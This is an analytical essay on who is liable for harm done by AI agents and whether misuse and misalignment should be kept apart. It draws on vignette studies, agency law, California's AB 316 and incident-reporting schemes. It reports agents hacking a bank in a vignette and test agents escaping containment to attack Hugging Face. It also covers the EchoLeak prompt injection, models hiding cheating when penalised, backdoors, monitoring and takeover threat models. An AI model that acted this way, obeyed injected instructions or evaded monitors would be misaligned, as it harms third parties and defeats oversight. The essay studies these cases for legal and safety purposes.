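In the fourth study, the developer's rating was high in both versions. In the open-ended version, Brown's causal rating fell from 51 to 38 when the story included the developer, but the new story also put Brown at fault for going shopping and leaving the system unsupervised. The system's rating did not change significantly, and neither did Brown's causal rating in the instructed version. The size of the 13-point fall is uncertain because it was barely statistically significant and the researchers recruited the two groups for separate studies. If the fall is real, a careless user facing a lawsuit would gain by drawing attention to the developer, but a user who had ordered the crime would gain little.

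The last study split the system into two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an agentic tool that carried them out. In the open-ended version, participants rated the tool 78, the model 69 and Brown 25. The tool's higher rating is odd, because the model had turned Brown's request into a plan to hack the bank and directed the tool to carry it out. Being closest to the harm seems to raise the rating, at least when both candidates are software.

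### What the ratings cannot show

Brown's causal rating for the open-ended hack was 51 when the story described one system and 25 when it described the same system as two components. He did the same thing in both stories, and his contribution to the theft cannot depend on how many components a story mentions. The ratings are good evidence of how people divide responsibility among the candidates presented to them, but they do not measure how much responsibility Brown actually has.

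The wording probably also raised Brown's ratings in the instructed version, the only one that calls him "a malicious user". Each story states who decided what. Participants who read the open-ended version were told that the system had chosen hacking "autonomously", but in a real dispute the user and the developer would probably argue about that. Carro and Lagnado point out that their participants came from two rich countries and gave opinions about a fictional case, and that they might behave differently in a real one.

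Even with these limits, the findings matter to the law. Hart and Honoré argued that legal judgments of causation draw on common sense, and juries decide causation in many American civil cases. If jurors think like these participants, they will hold the developer more responsible than its distance from the theft would suggest, and a defendant can change how they judge everyone else by adding another party to its account of events.

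### Acting within authority, and going off on a frolic

A civil court can hold several parties liable for one loss, each for a different reason, so it does not have to choose between misuse and misalignment. It can hold Brown liable for ordering the theft, the developer for releasing an unsafe system, and an operator for removing a safeguard. Participants gave the system 80 for causing the open-ended hack, but the law does not treat it as a person, so any compensation has to come from somebody else.

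Courts already have rules for harm done by one person working for another. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) explain when an agent has legal authority to act. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal instructs and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal has consented to. In their example, someone hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do this, because the request was urgent and the principal didn't mention price.

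If we treat the system as an agent in the legal sense, the open-ended hack was outside its authority, because no reasonable assistant could have believed that Brown's request covered bank robbery.

This is a useful finding about Brown and the system, but it does not settle whom the bank can sue. The rules on authority mostly determine whether an agent's deals bind its principal. They would matter in the Davos case, where an agent promised money that its user had not agreed to spend. The organisers could argue that the user had given the agent apparent authority, meaning authority that an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's own conduct. Desai and Riedl point out that without some protection for outsiders, principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

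When an employee injures someone, the employer's liability usually depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. If so, the employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver goes two streets out of the way to buy a coffee and hits a cyclist, this is a "detour", and the employer will probably still be liable. If the driver takes the van to the seaside for the day and hits a cyclist there, this is a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for personal reasons, and the employer is not liable as employer.

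The power-seeking hack is like a frolic because the system robbed the bank for its own ends, but the open-ended hack is not, because the system was raising money for Brown. An employer can be liable when an employee uses forbidden means to try to do the job, though a court might well decide that bank robbery was too far from any normal job. Participants rated the two hacks almost identically, but the frolic rule treats them differently because it takes account of whose purpose the agent was serving.

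If, however, the principal specifies only the result and leaves the method to the person doing the work, that person is normally an independent contractor, and the principal is generally not liable for their wrongs. Under this rule, Brown has a good defence against the claim for the open-ended hack, because he had no say in how the system made the money.

### Tool use, joint planning and drift

*Acting with AI* fits these rules to AI agents. Its four questions about an agent's log, such as whether a chain of subgoals connects the user's objective to the harmful step, sort each step into one of three kinds:

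- In tool use, a person controls the system step by step, as with a calculator or a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- In joint planning, the person and the system each supply part of the plan. Usually the person sets a goal and the system chooses the means. The contractor rule then protects the user from automatic liability for those means.
- In autonomous drift, the system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, or takes steps with no logged connection to the user's goal. The user's liability ends, as an employer's does in a frolic, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the system drift without checking.

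Joint planning can also involve the system recommending an action and a person carrying it out. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), American lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court penalised them. The paper would divide responsibility in such a case based on whether the system had presented its answers with false certainty and whether the lawyers had ignored warnings to check them.

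The scheme borrows from Bratman's theory of how people plan together, in which each person intends to reach a shared goal partly through the other's contribution. The paper argues that users treat AI systems as if they shared plans with people, though it does not claim that they really do. It also argues that one can find the point in a log where the system's plan diverged from the user's.

The scheme can divide a single incident into stages, as in the case of the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. The paper classifies the user's original delegation as joint planning. The interaction moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, because the user had not asked for one. The agent then published the post without anyone's approval, which raises the question of whether the system should have been designed to allow unreviewed claims about a named person. The user's liability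 would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could bear the main liability for the lack of review.

The classification of the middle step as drift is doubtful. The user had told the agent to respond as it liked, and its personality file included an instruction not to back down. The agent could plausibly have reasoned from these instructions to attacking the person who rejected the code, and under the paper's rule, a step that can be reached this way is joint planning by unauthorised means, not drift. The difference matters most to the user, because drift would end the user's liability for the step, while under joint planning a user who had knowingly granted sweeping freedom could still have to pay a share.

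The contractor rule is also an awkward fit. It protects inattentive users who give few instructions better than users who supervise closely, which discourages supervision. The paper reduces this problem by making users partly liable if they knowingly grant blanket authority. A bank robbed by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but it cannot sue an AI system. The paper therefore makes the developer liable, comparing the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. Holding the developer liable is sensible, but the reason for it comes from the law on dangerous products, not the contractor rule.

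The whole scheme depends on logs, and the company that keeps them may have the most to lose. *Acting with AI* recommends that courts hold missing or altered logs against whoever controlled them. It also acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against decided cases.

### Defective products and shares of fault

Someone injured by a defective product can usually claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. But if the complaint is about the design, they often have to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving carelessness. For the open-ended hack, an alternative is easy to describe. *Acting with AI* would require a system to describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it, and a system designed this way would have asked Brown before touching anyone's account. The paper accepts that people may get used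 to confirmation requests and stop reading them, as many users of programming agents seem to have done.

It can be unclear who counts as the manufacturer of an AI system once an operator has added instructions or a customer has retrained it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Suppose a customer retrains a model to write insecure code and it starts giving malicious advice to other people. A developer that sells retraining as a service could hardly call the retraining unforeseeable, though it might argue that the effect was.

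When several parties are at fault, a court can assign each a percentage of the blame, a method called comparative fault. The injured party's own share reduces what it can recover. Suppose the open-ended hack costs the bank $10 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to Brown and 10% to the bank for neglecting its security. The bank can then recover $9 million. If Brown has no money, the amount the bank collects depends on a separate rule, which varies among American states. Under "joint and several" liability, the bank can collect the whole $9 million from the developer, which is left with a worthless $3 million claim against Brown. If each party owes only its own share, the bank gets $6 million.

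The rule about who bears the loss when someone cannot pay may therefore matter as much as the percentages. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would allow joint and several liability and base each party's share on its "actual contribution to the harm". This standard is hard to apply because, as with the false insurance claims, the facts may fit several divisions. A jury's percentages are thus a judgment about what is fair, not a measurement of what each party caused.

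### What California has ruled out

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from trying to avoid responsibility by arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that the plaintiff says caused harm. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

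The law leaves other defences in place, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity. The law also does not make anyone liable by itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was before the legislature, points out that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

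In the open-ended version, Brown could not defend himself by saying that the system robbed the bank on its own. He could say that he had no reason to expect a crime and that the developer should have tested the system better. The developer could not blame the system's independence either, but it could produce its safety tests and, in the instructed version, point to Brown's order. The statute prevents both from blaming the system and leaving the bank with nobody to sue, but it does not decide which of them is responsible.

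A developer that wants to show it could not have foreseen the robbery will describe how the system compared its options and settled on hacking. It would have used the same evidence to make the forbidden argument that the system acted alone. The evidence may still help to show that the developer took reasonable care, but a court cannot accept the system's autonomy as an excuse in itself.

The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as barring all such evidence. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remain. The statute permits evidence about the fault of any other "entity" but doesn't define the word. A defendant might argue in court that the AI system is such an entity, but this would revive an argument that another clause forbids.

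The ban was largely preventive. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with such an argument. The committee cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

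California's rule does not excuse users or developers just because an action was wholly the AI system's, even if it counts as the system's by every philosophical test. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that attribution settles responsibility. The attribution view could still be right about which label to use, but the label would not determine who pays in a California civil court.

### Who might be liable for the July 2026 intrusion

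Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without a human telling it to. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argued that the law can deal with many everyday errors and that the harder questions come when delegation turns into loss of control.

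The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control, but liability is in one respect easier to assign than in the bank case. OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so no separate user would share its liability. Negligence looks like the most promising claim. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI switched off safeguards for agents skilled at hacking, and that it resumed the tests on 7 July after finding that agents had taken control of one of its internal services. If California law applied, OpenAI could not use the agents' autonomy as a defence.

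OpenAI could still argue that nobody foresaw an attack on an outside company. The strength of this argument depends on how precisely a court describes the danger. *Acting with AI* discusses a proposal to judge foreseeability at a general level, so that alignment failures count as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted a particular one. It accepts that this approach helps to show that a developer owed some duty of care, but not how to divide the fault. Moving from OpenAI's internal service to another company's systems was a large step, but it was much easier to imagine once the agents had taken over the internal service.

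Other ways to hold OpenAI responsible look less promising. Product liability fits badly because OpenAI had not sold or released the research model behind most of the attack. Criminal law generally requires intent to break in, and no one has reported that OpenAI's staff ordered an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the damage, which could reduce what OpenAI had to pay but probably wouldn't remove its liability.

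Whether the attack was a specification failure or misalignment would make little difference to the compensation. It would mostly affect whether Hugging Face criticised OpenAI's wording of the task, its rewards in training or its failure to contain the agents. If a customer had been running the agents, the distinction would matter much more, because the customer would be responsible for a badly worded task and the developer for a bad tendency in the model.

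The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would address such attacks more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Hugging Face attack looks like a central case, since Hugging Face had no part in the test and OpenAI did not want the attack. In the instructed hack, Brown intended the action but the developer did not, so the developer would be liable only if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer. The sponsorship that an agent agreed to in Davos might fall outside the rule, because the person it harmed was the user, not a third party.

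A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further in one way, by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control, and courts could decide the developer's liability without working out who chose what. But a rule for catastrophes would probably not help with a break-in at one company, and it could make a careful developer pay for a crime that a determined user had planned.

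### An agent that cannot owe or fear anything

Desai and Riedl doubt that the law should treat AI systems as agents. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. A human agent owes duties of loyalty and care to the principal, and one who breaches them may lose pay, owe damages or even go to prison. The threat of these penalties helps keep human agents in line. A program has no money or liberty to lose, and Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate the negative scores that systems receive in training with pain or punishment.

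The objection is strong against any scheme that relies on the system's own duties to protect people. It is weaker against making a principal pay for what an agent does, because the reasons for that rule concern the victim and the principal. The victim needs compensation from someone who can afford it, and an employer who has to pay will take more care in hiring and supervision. Both reasons still apply when software does the work. But the law loses a second safeguard, because a human employee whose boss hints at a crime has a personal reason to refuse, whereas an AI system will refuse only if somebody has built it to.

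Desai and Riedl respond by treating agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They want developers to train systems to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they say current alignment work neglects. They also rely on application programming interfaces, the defined entry points through which one program makes requests of another. An agent can buy blueberries from a shop's website only if the shop's software accepts the order, so the shop can limit what any agent does there, whatever the agent's user has asked for.

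This is a good answer for shopping, the kind of case they mostly discuss. It is much less reassuring for the bank or Hugging Face, because neither had agreed to deal with the agents that broke in, and an entry point restrains only agents that cannot get around it.

O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI would place legal duties directly on AI agents. Given Desai and Riedl's objection, fining an agent for breaking such a duty would achieve nothing. The duty could still give developers a standard to train towards, and a court could treat a breach by the system as evidence that the developer was at fault.

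## Whether the distinction should be kept

A court can decide who pays for the bank robbery without calling it misuse or misalignment. One argument for keeping the labels is that they help people prevent the next robbery. On this view, the label should depend on the remedy needed to do that, regardless of who acted.

### Letting the remedy decide the label

Shah and colleagues drew up Google DeepMind's areas of risk on this principle, and they give misuse and misalignment separate sets of defences.

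The proposed approach to misuse is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. The developer first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and adds defences only if it could. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit risky models to vetted users, watch accounts for suspicious activity and guard the model's weights against theft. The developer then tests these defences by trying to misuse the model. Its testers get advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than they can.

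Training is the first line of defence against misalignment. Developers look for better ways to judge a system's work, including with help from other AI systems, and use those judgments to correct the system. As a second line of defence, developers assume that the training has failed and treat the system like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

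The label can then differ from the one implied by the attribution view. Even if the developer decides that the break-in in the instructed hack was the system's own action, it would call the problem misuse, because the remedies are to teach the system to refuse and to close Brown's account.

However, a harm may have more than one remedy. In the invented insurance figures, repairing the system and replacing the dishonest user each removed most of the same false claims, so the remedies gave no reason to prefer either label. The remedy also depends on who is looking for one. The bank cannot retrain the system or change what Brown wants, but it can repair the flaw in its software, which is neither misuse nor misalignment.

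### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether people should give up the distinction altogether. He calls the talk a provocation, but it contains a definite argument:

1. People now use AI systems as tools. As systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to go and do something on its own.
2. After that instruction, a misused agent and a misaligned one will look the same in many ways.
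3. Technical work to prevent misuse and technical work to prevent misalignment largely overlap.
4. For governance, both problems change radically depending on which actors are involved.
5. So the first step, in which a person does or does not give a harmful instruction, may be the wrong basis for dividing up threats.

The second premise is roughly true for anyone watching from outside. The bank's records could show the same break-in whether or not Brown had ordered it, but the agent's own records would show more. In the spying campaign that Anthropic detected, the attackers gave the first instruction and then kept making important decisions during each attack. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, which an agent with orders to attack Hugging Face would have had no reason to write. The first step is also often easy to check, since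 it is usually a written prompt.

Ngo supports the third premise with pairs of similar problems. Monitoring users requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring AI systems. A deceptively aligned system behaves well until some change leads it to pursue a different policy, and a backdoored system behaves well until it meets a trigger that somebody planted. In both cases, researchers have to find the rare inputs that radically change the system's behaviour. He also compares hidden messages between AI systems with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a system's restrictions. Both are inputs from someone else that make a system do something bad.

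*AI-enabled coups*, an online essay about small groups using AI to seize power, supports him. It argues that its scenarios largely apply to a takeover by AI itself, and that many of the same measures would help against both. These include auditing systems for secret loyalties, monitoring what they do and stopping insiders from tampering with their training.

The same kind of monitoring can catch both misuse and misalignment, but that does not show that they have the same causes. Such monitoring could have caught both the spies and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts, while OpenAI responded to the agents by shutting down a model. Similarly, a developer that finds a backdoor has to work out who planted it and how they got in, but if training produced the change in behaviour, the developer has to change the training.

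Misuse and misalignment also differ when the developer acts on its findings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. Shah and colleagues warn against training on a monitor's findings for the same reason. Banning a user may also teach that user to avoid detection, but it does not make the system itself more evasive.

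Ngo's example for the fourth premise is biological weapons. He says states have probably built most of the worst ones, and will have powerful models whether or not developers publish theirs. Someone mainly worried about states might therefore want more open models, to help defenders, whereas the usual worry is that terrorists will use open models to build the weapons. The threat from misalignment also depends on where a system is deployed. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that an AI company has released to a million people, or one in use throughout a major military.

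This is the best part of the argument and exposes a weakness in remedies designed by developers. Vetting users does not restrain the company that does the vetting, or a government that can order the company to remove the safeguards. But the power of the actors is a reason to ask a further question while keeping the old one. Two equally powerful armies need different reforms if one has drones that carry out an unlawful order and the other has drones that ignore a lawful one.

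### Coalitions of people and AI systems

Ngo would replace "misuse" and "misalignment" with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power in illegitimate ways. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He argues that we usually do not need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge of such a group, and that its members may not know either. He instead sorts coalitions by size, associating small ones with the risk that AI spreads too widely and large ones with the risk that too few people control it. He fears that concern about AI safety will split along party lines over these two risks, and hopes that one frame could cover both.

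Ignoring the distinction works well for stopping an attack in progress, since a bank can block the intruders without knowing who leads them. It works less well for prevention, because the effect of better alignment depends on who is in charge. If an AI system is using people for its own ends, training later systems to follow human wishes addresses the cause. If criminals are in charge, the same training gives them a more reliable tool, a tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. Arresting the people involved might end the attacks in the second case but not in the first.

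The definition also leaves out most of the incidents discussed so far. The agent that promised a Davos sponsorship was not trying to seize power, and neither was Operator when it emailed the wrong person. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. This is not a flaw for Ngo's purposes, since he is writing about the threat from AGI, but anyone classifying everyday incidents would need other terms.

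### Recklessness

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older labels "accident" and "misuse". He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it may come from an obvious risk that developers did not take seriously enough, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. Neither word describes such a person. He objects mainly to treating the two as the only alternatives.

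Some of the replies, like Rohin Shah's about the Boeing crashes, were about the word "accident", but Steven Byrnes raised a more important point. An AGI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Byrnes finds that newcomers tend to assume the second even after repeated explanations, so there has to be some way to distinguish the two cases. CSIS reports that policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment, which is a practical reason to keep a separate word for it.

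Rob Bensinger also thought the underlying distinction was natural, since it depends only on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If someone tried to use an AGI to become a dictator but failed to align it, Bensinger would class the resulting disaster as an accident, because the person's aims made no difference to what happened. Another commenter had suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger replied that researchers who did not feel reckless would assume the warning was not about them, and that the discussion would shift from the AI's properties to the developers' psychology.

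Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and that even what designers intend can be unclear. Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse are poor categories for extinction risk. In a war between two countries, each with an AGI trying to win, everyone might die in the crossfire. Byrnes would not call that an accident or misuse, because both systems would be doing what their side wanted.

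Krueger and the critics are mostly asking different questions. One is whether anybody wanted the outcome, and the other is how carelessly people behaved if nobody did. Both matter in criminal law, which distinguishes someone who intends a harm from someone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk of it. One answer is not enough in the case of the would-be dictator. Calling the outcome an "accident" correctly directs engineers to the failure of alignment, but it leaves out the attempted seizure of power, which would matter to any prosecutor.

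In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that the words "misaligned" and "rogue" hide OpenAI's decisions in the Hugging Face case. They describe a 64-day sequence of failures. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it was not allowed, but did not shut anything down. On 29 July, the company found one last version of the model still running. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with the test environment and management's decisions. They warn that starting with the model's behaviour risks building the company's defence for it.

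This is good advice for the regulators and state attorneys general now investigating OpenAI, because they are examining the company's conduct. But a finding of misalignment need not excuse the company, since its training had rewarded similar behaviour. An investigation that stopped at the missed warnings might lead to better alarms but leave the model's tendency toward this behaviour unchanged.

### Recording several causes

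Air accident investigators avoid much of this argument by recording several causes for one crash. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. A pilot's error can appear in the same record as the airline's poor planning. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, with three groups of causes:

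- System factors are choices in building the agent, such as its training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors are the conditions in which it worked, including an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a planted instruction.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

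They apply the groups to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. The system factor was that the software around the model failed to filter the email or block the outgoing information. The contextual factor was that an attacker had put the email in an inbox the assistant could read. The cognitive error was that the assistant either mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Public information was not enough to tell which. If a cause fits two groups, they advise putting it in the one that best helps investigators find a correction.

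Insurers have a similar interest in causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an incident reported only as "the chatbot hallucinated" could have been caused by poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or a badly written system prompt. Each cause needs a different precaution.

Recording several causes also helps with incidents that fit neither label well. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Claude models in hacking exercises had been told that they had no internet access, but they reached real systems. In one case, the model published a malicious software package, and 15 machines installed it. A record of this incident could list the false statement about internet access, the open connection and the model's handling of any signs that the targets were real. Anthropic calls one such failure "biased reasoning",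 which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

Lemieux and Abouzeid, who take a criminological approach, also separate evidence that an agent did something from evidence about why. They match each explanation with a remedy. If an agent breaks the rules because it cannot reach its goal by permitted means, the developer should set achievable tasks and give it an approved way to stop. If the problem is an unguarded target, someone should guard it. They divide responsibility for prevention among developers, operators, testing partners and the platforms that agents reach, and keep this separate from blame and legal liability. Their 18 incidents are all ones that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they show that these explanations are plausible, but not how often each one is correct.

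### What databases and reporting rules record

Current databases only partly work this way. The tracker behind MIT's *Incident overview* applies the coding by Slattery and colleagues to real incidents, giving a single answer on who caused each harm and whether they meant it. A language model tags the incidents, about half of them as intentional harm. The AI Incident Database, which supplies those incidents, hosts several classifications, one of which marks technical causes as "known" or "potential". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody has applied any of these classifications to the whole database.

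Two studies split the question into separate fields. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which covers 202 incidents, classifies causes separately from the entities responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901, records whether each harm came from misuse and, if so, whether the misuser was the deployer, a user or a third party. In another field, coders must choose the single layer where the harm first arose, such as the system's own behaviour or people's interaction with it.

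Among official schemes, the OECD framework set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) comes closest to recording several causes. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the form asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the system. Countries can choose whether to adopt the framework.

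The European Union has gone further towards a binding rule. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. A report under the code should give the chain of events and a root cause analysis that includes the factors behind the model's harmful outputs, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Sidhu and colleagues found that the template's questions about causes are open-ended, and that it leaves definitive root causes to the final report. Under the code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reporting an incident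 is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to name their own contribution.

American state laws use categories mainly to decide what developers must report. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", including loss of control that causes death or injury and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. The categories identify the event but not what else contributed to it.

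Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which the reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and then ticks every suspected factor that applies. The choices are data, model, system, deployment context, user behaviour, organisational context, gaps in governance or policy, external factors and "unknown". The table shows how someone might complete the form for the open-ended hack, with a column added for remedies.

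| Contributing factor | Box on the form | Change that might have prevented the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Brown set no limits on how to make the money | User behaviour | Brown rules out illegal methods |
| The system treated a crime as an acceptable means | Model | The developer retrains it |
| Nothing made the system ask before a drastic step | System | The developer requires confirmation |
| The bank's software had a flaw | External factors | The bank repairs it |

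On such a form, a person's bad intentions and a system's bad tendencies are two of several possible entries, and choosing one does not rule out the other. That seems the best use for the two labels. But a list of causes doesn't show which remedy to put first. Retraining the system would protect other banks from it, while repairing the flaw would protect only one bank, though from human thieves as well. A company could also tick many boxes to make its own failure look minor.

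On the proposed form, the "User behaviour" box would cover both Heyneman, who went to bed while his agent negotiated, and the spies who lied to Claude Code. The tick boxes would therefore no longer show the distinction that Byrnes and Bensinger wanted to keep, although a reporter could still explain it in the written description. Adding a question about whether anyone wanted the harm, and if so who, would preserve the distinction.

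Even a good form depends on what the person completing it knows. Public databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include the agent's prompts, reasoning or tool records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for a limited period, and longer when an incident needs investigation, so that investigators can request them. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, so a full investigation of incidents involving their agents may be impossible.
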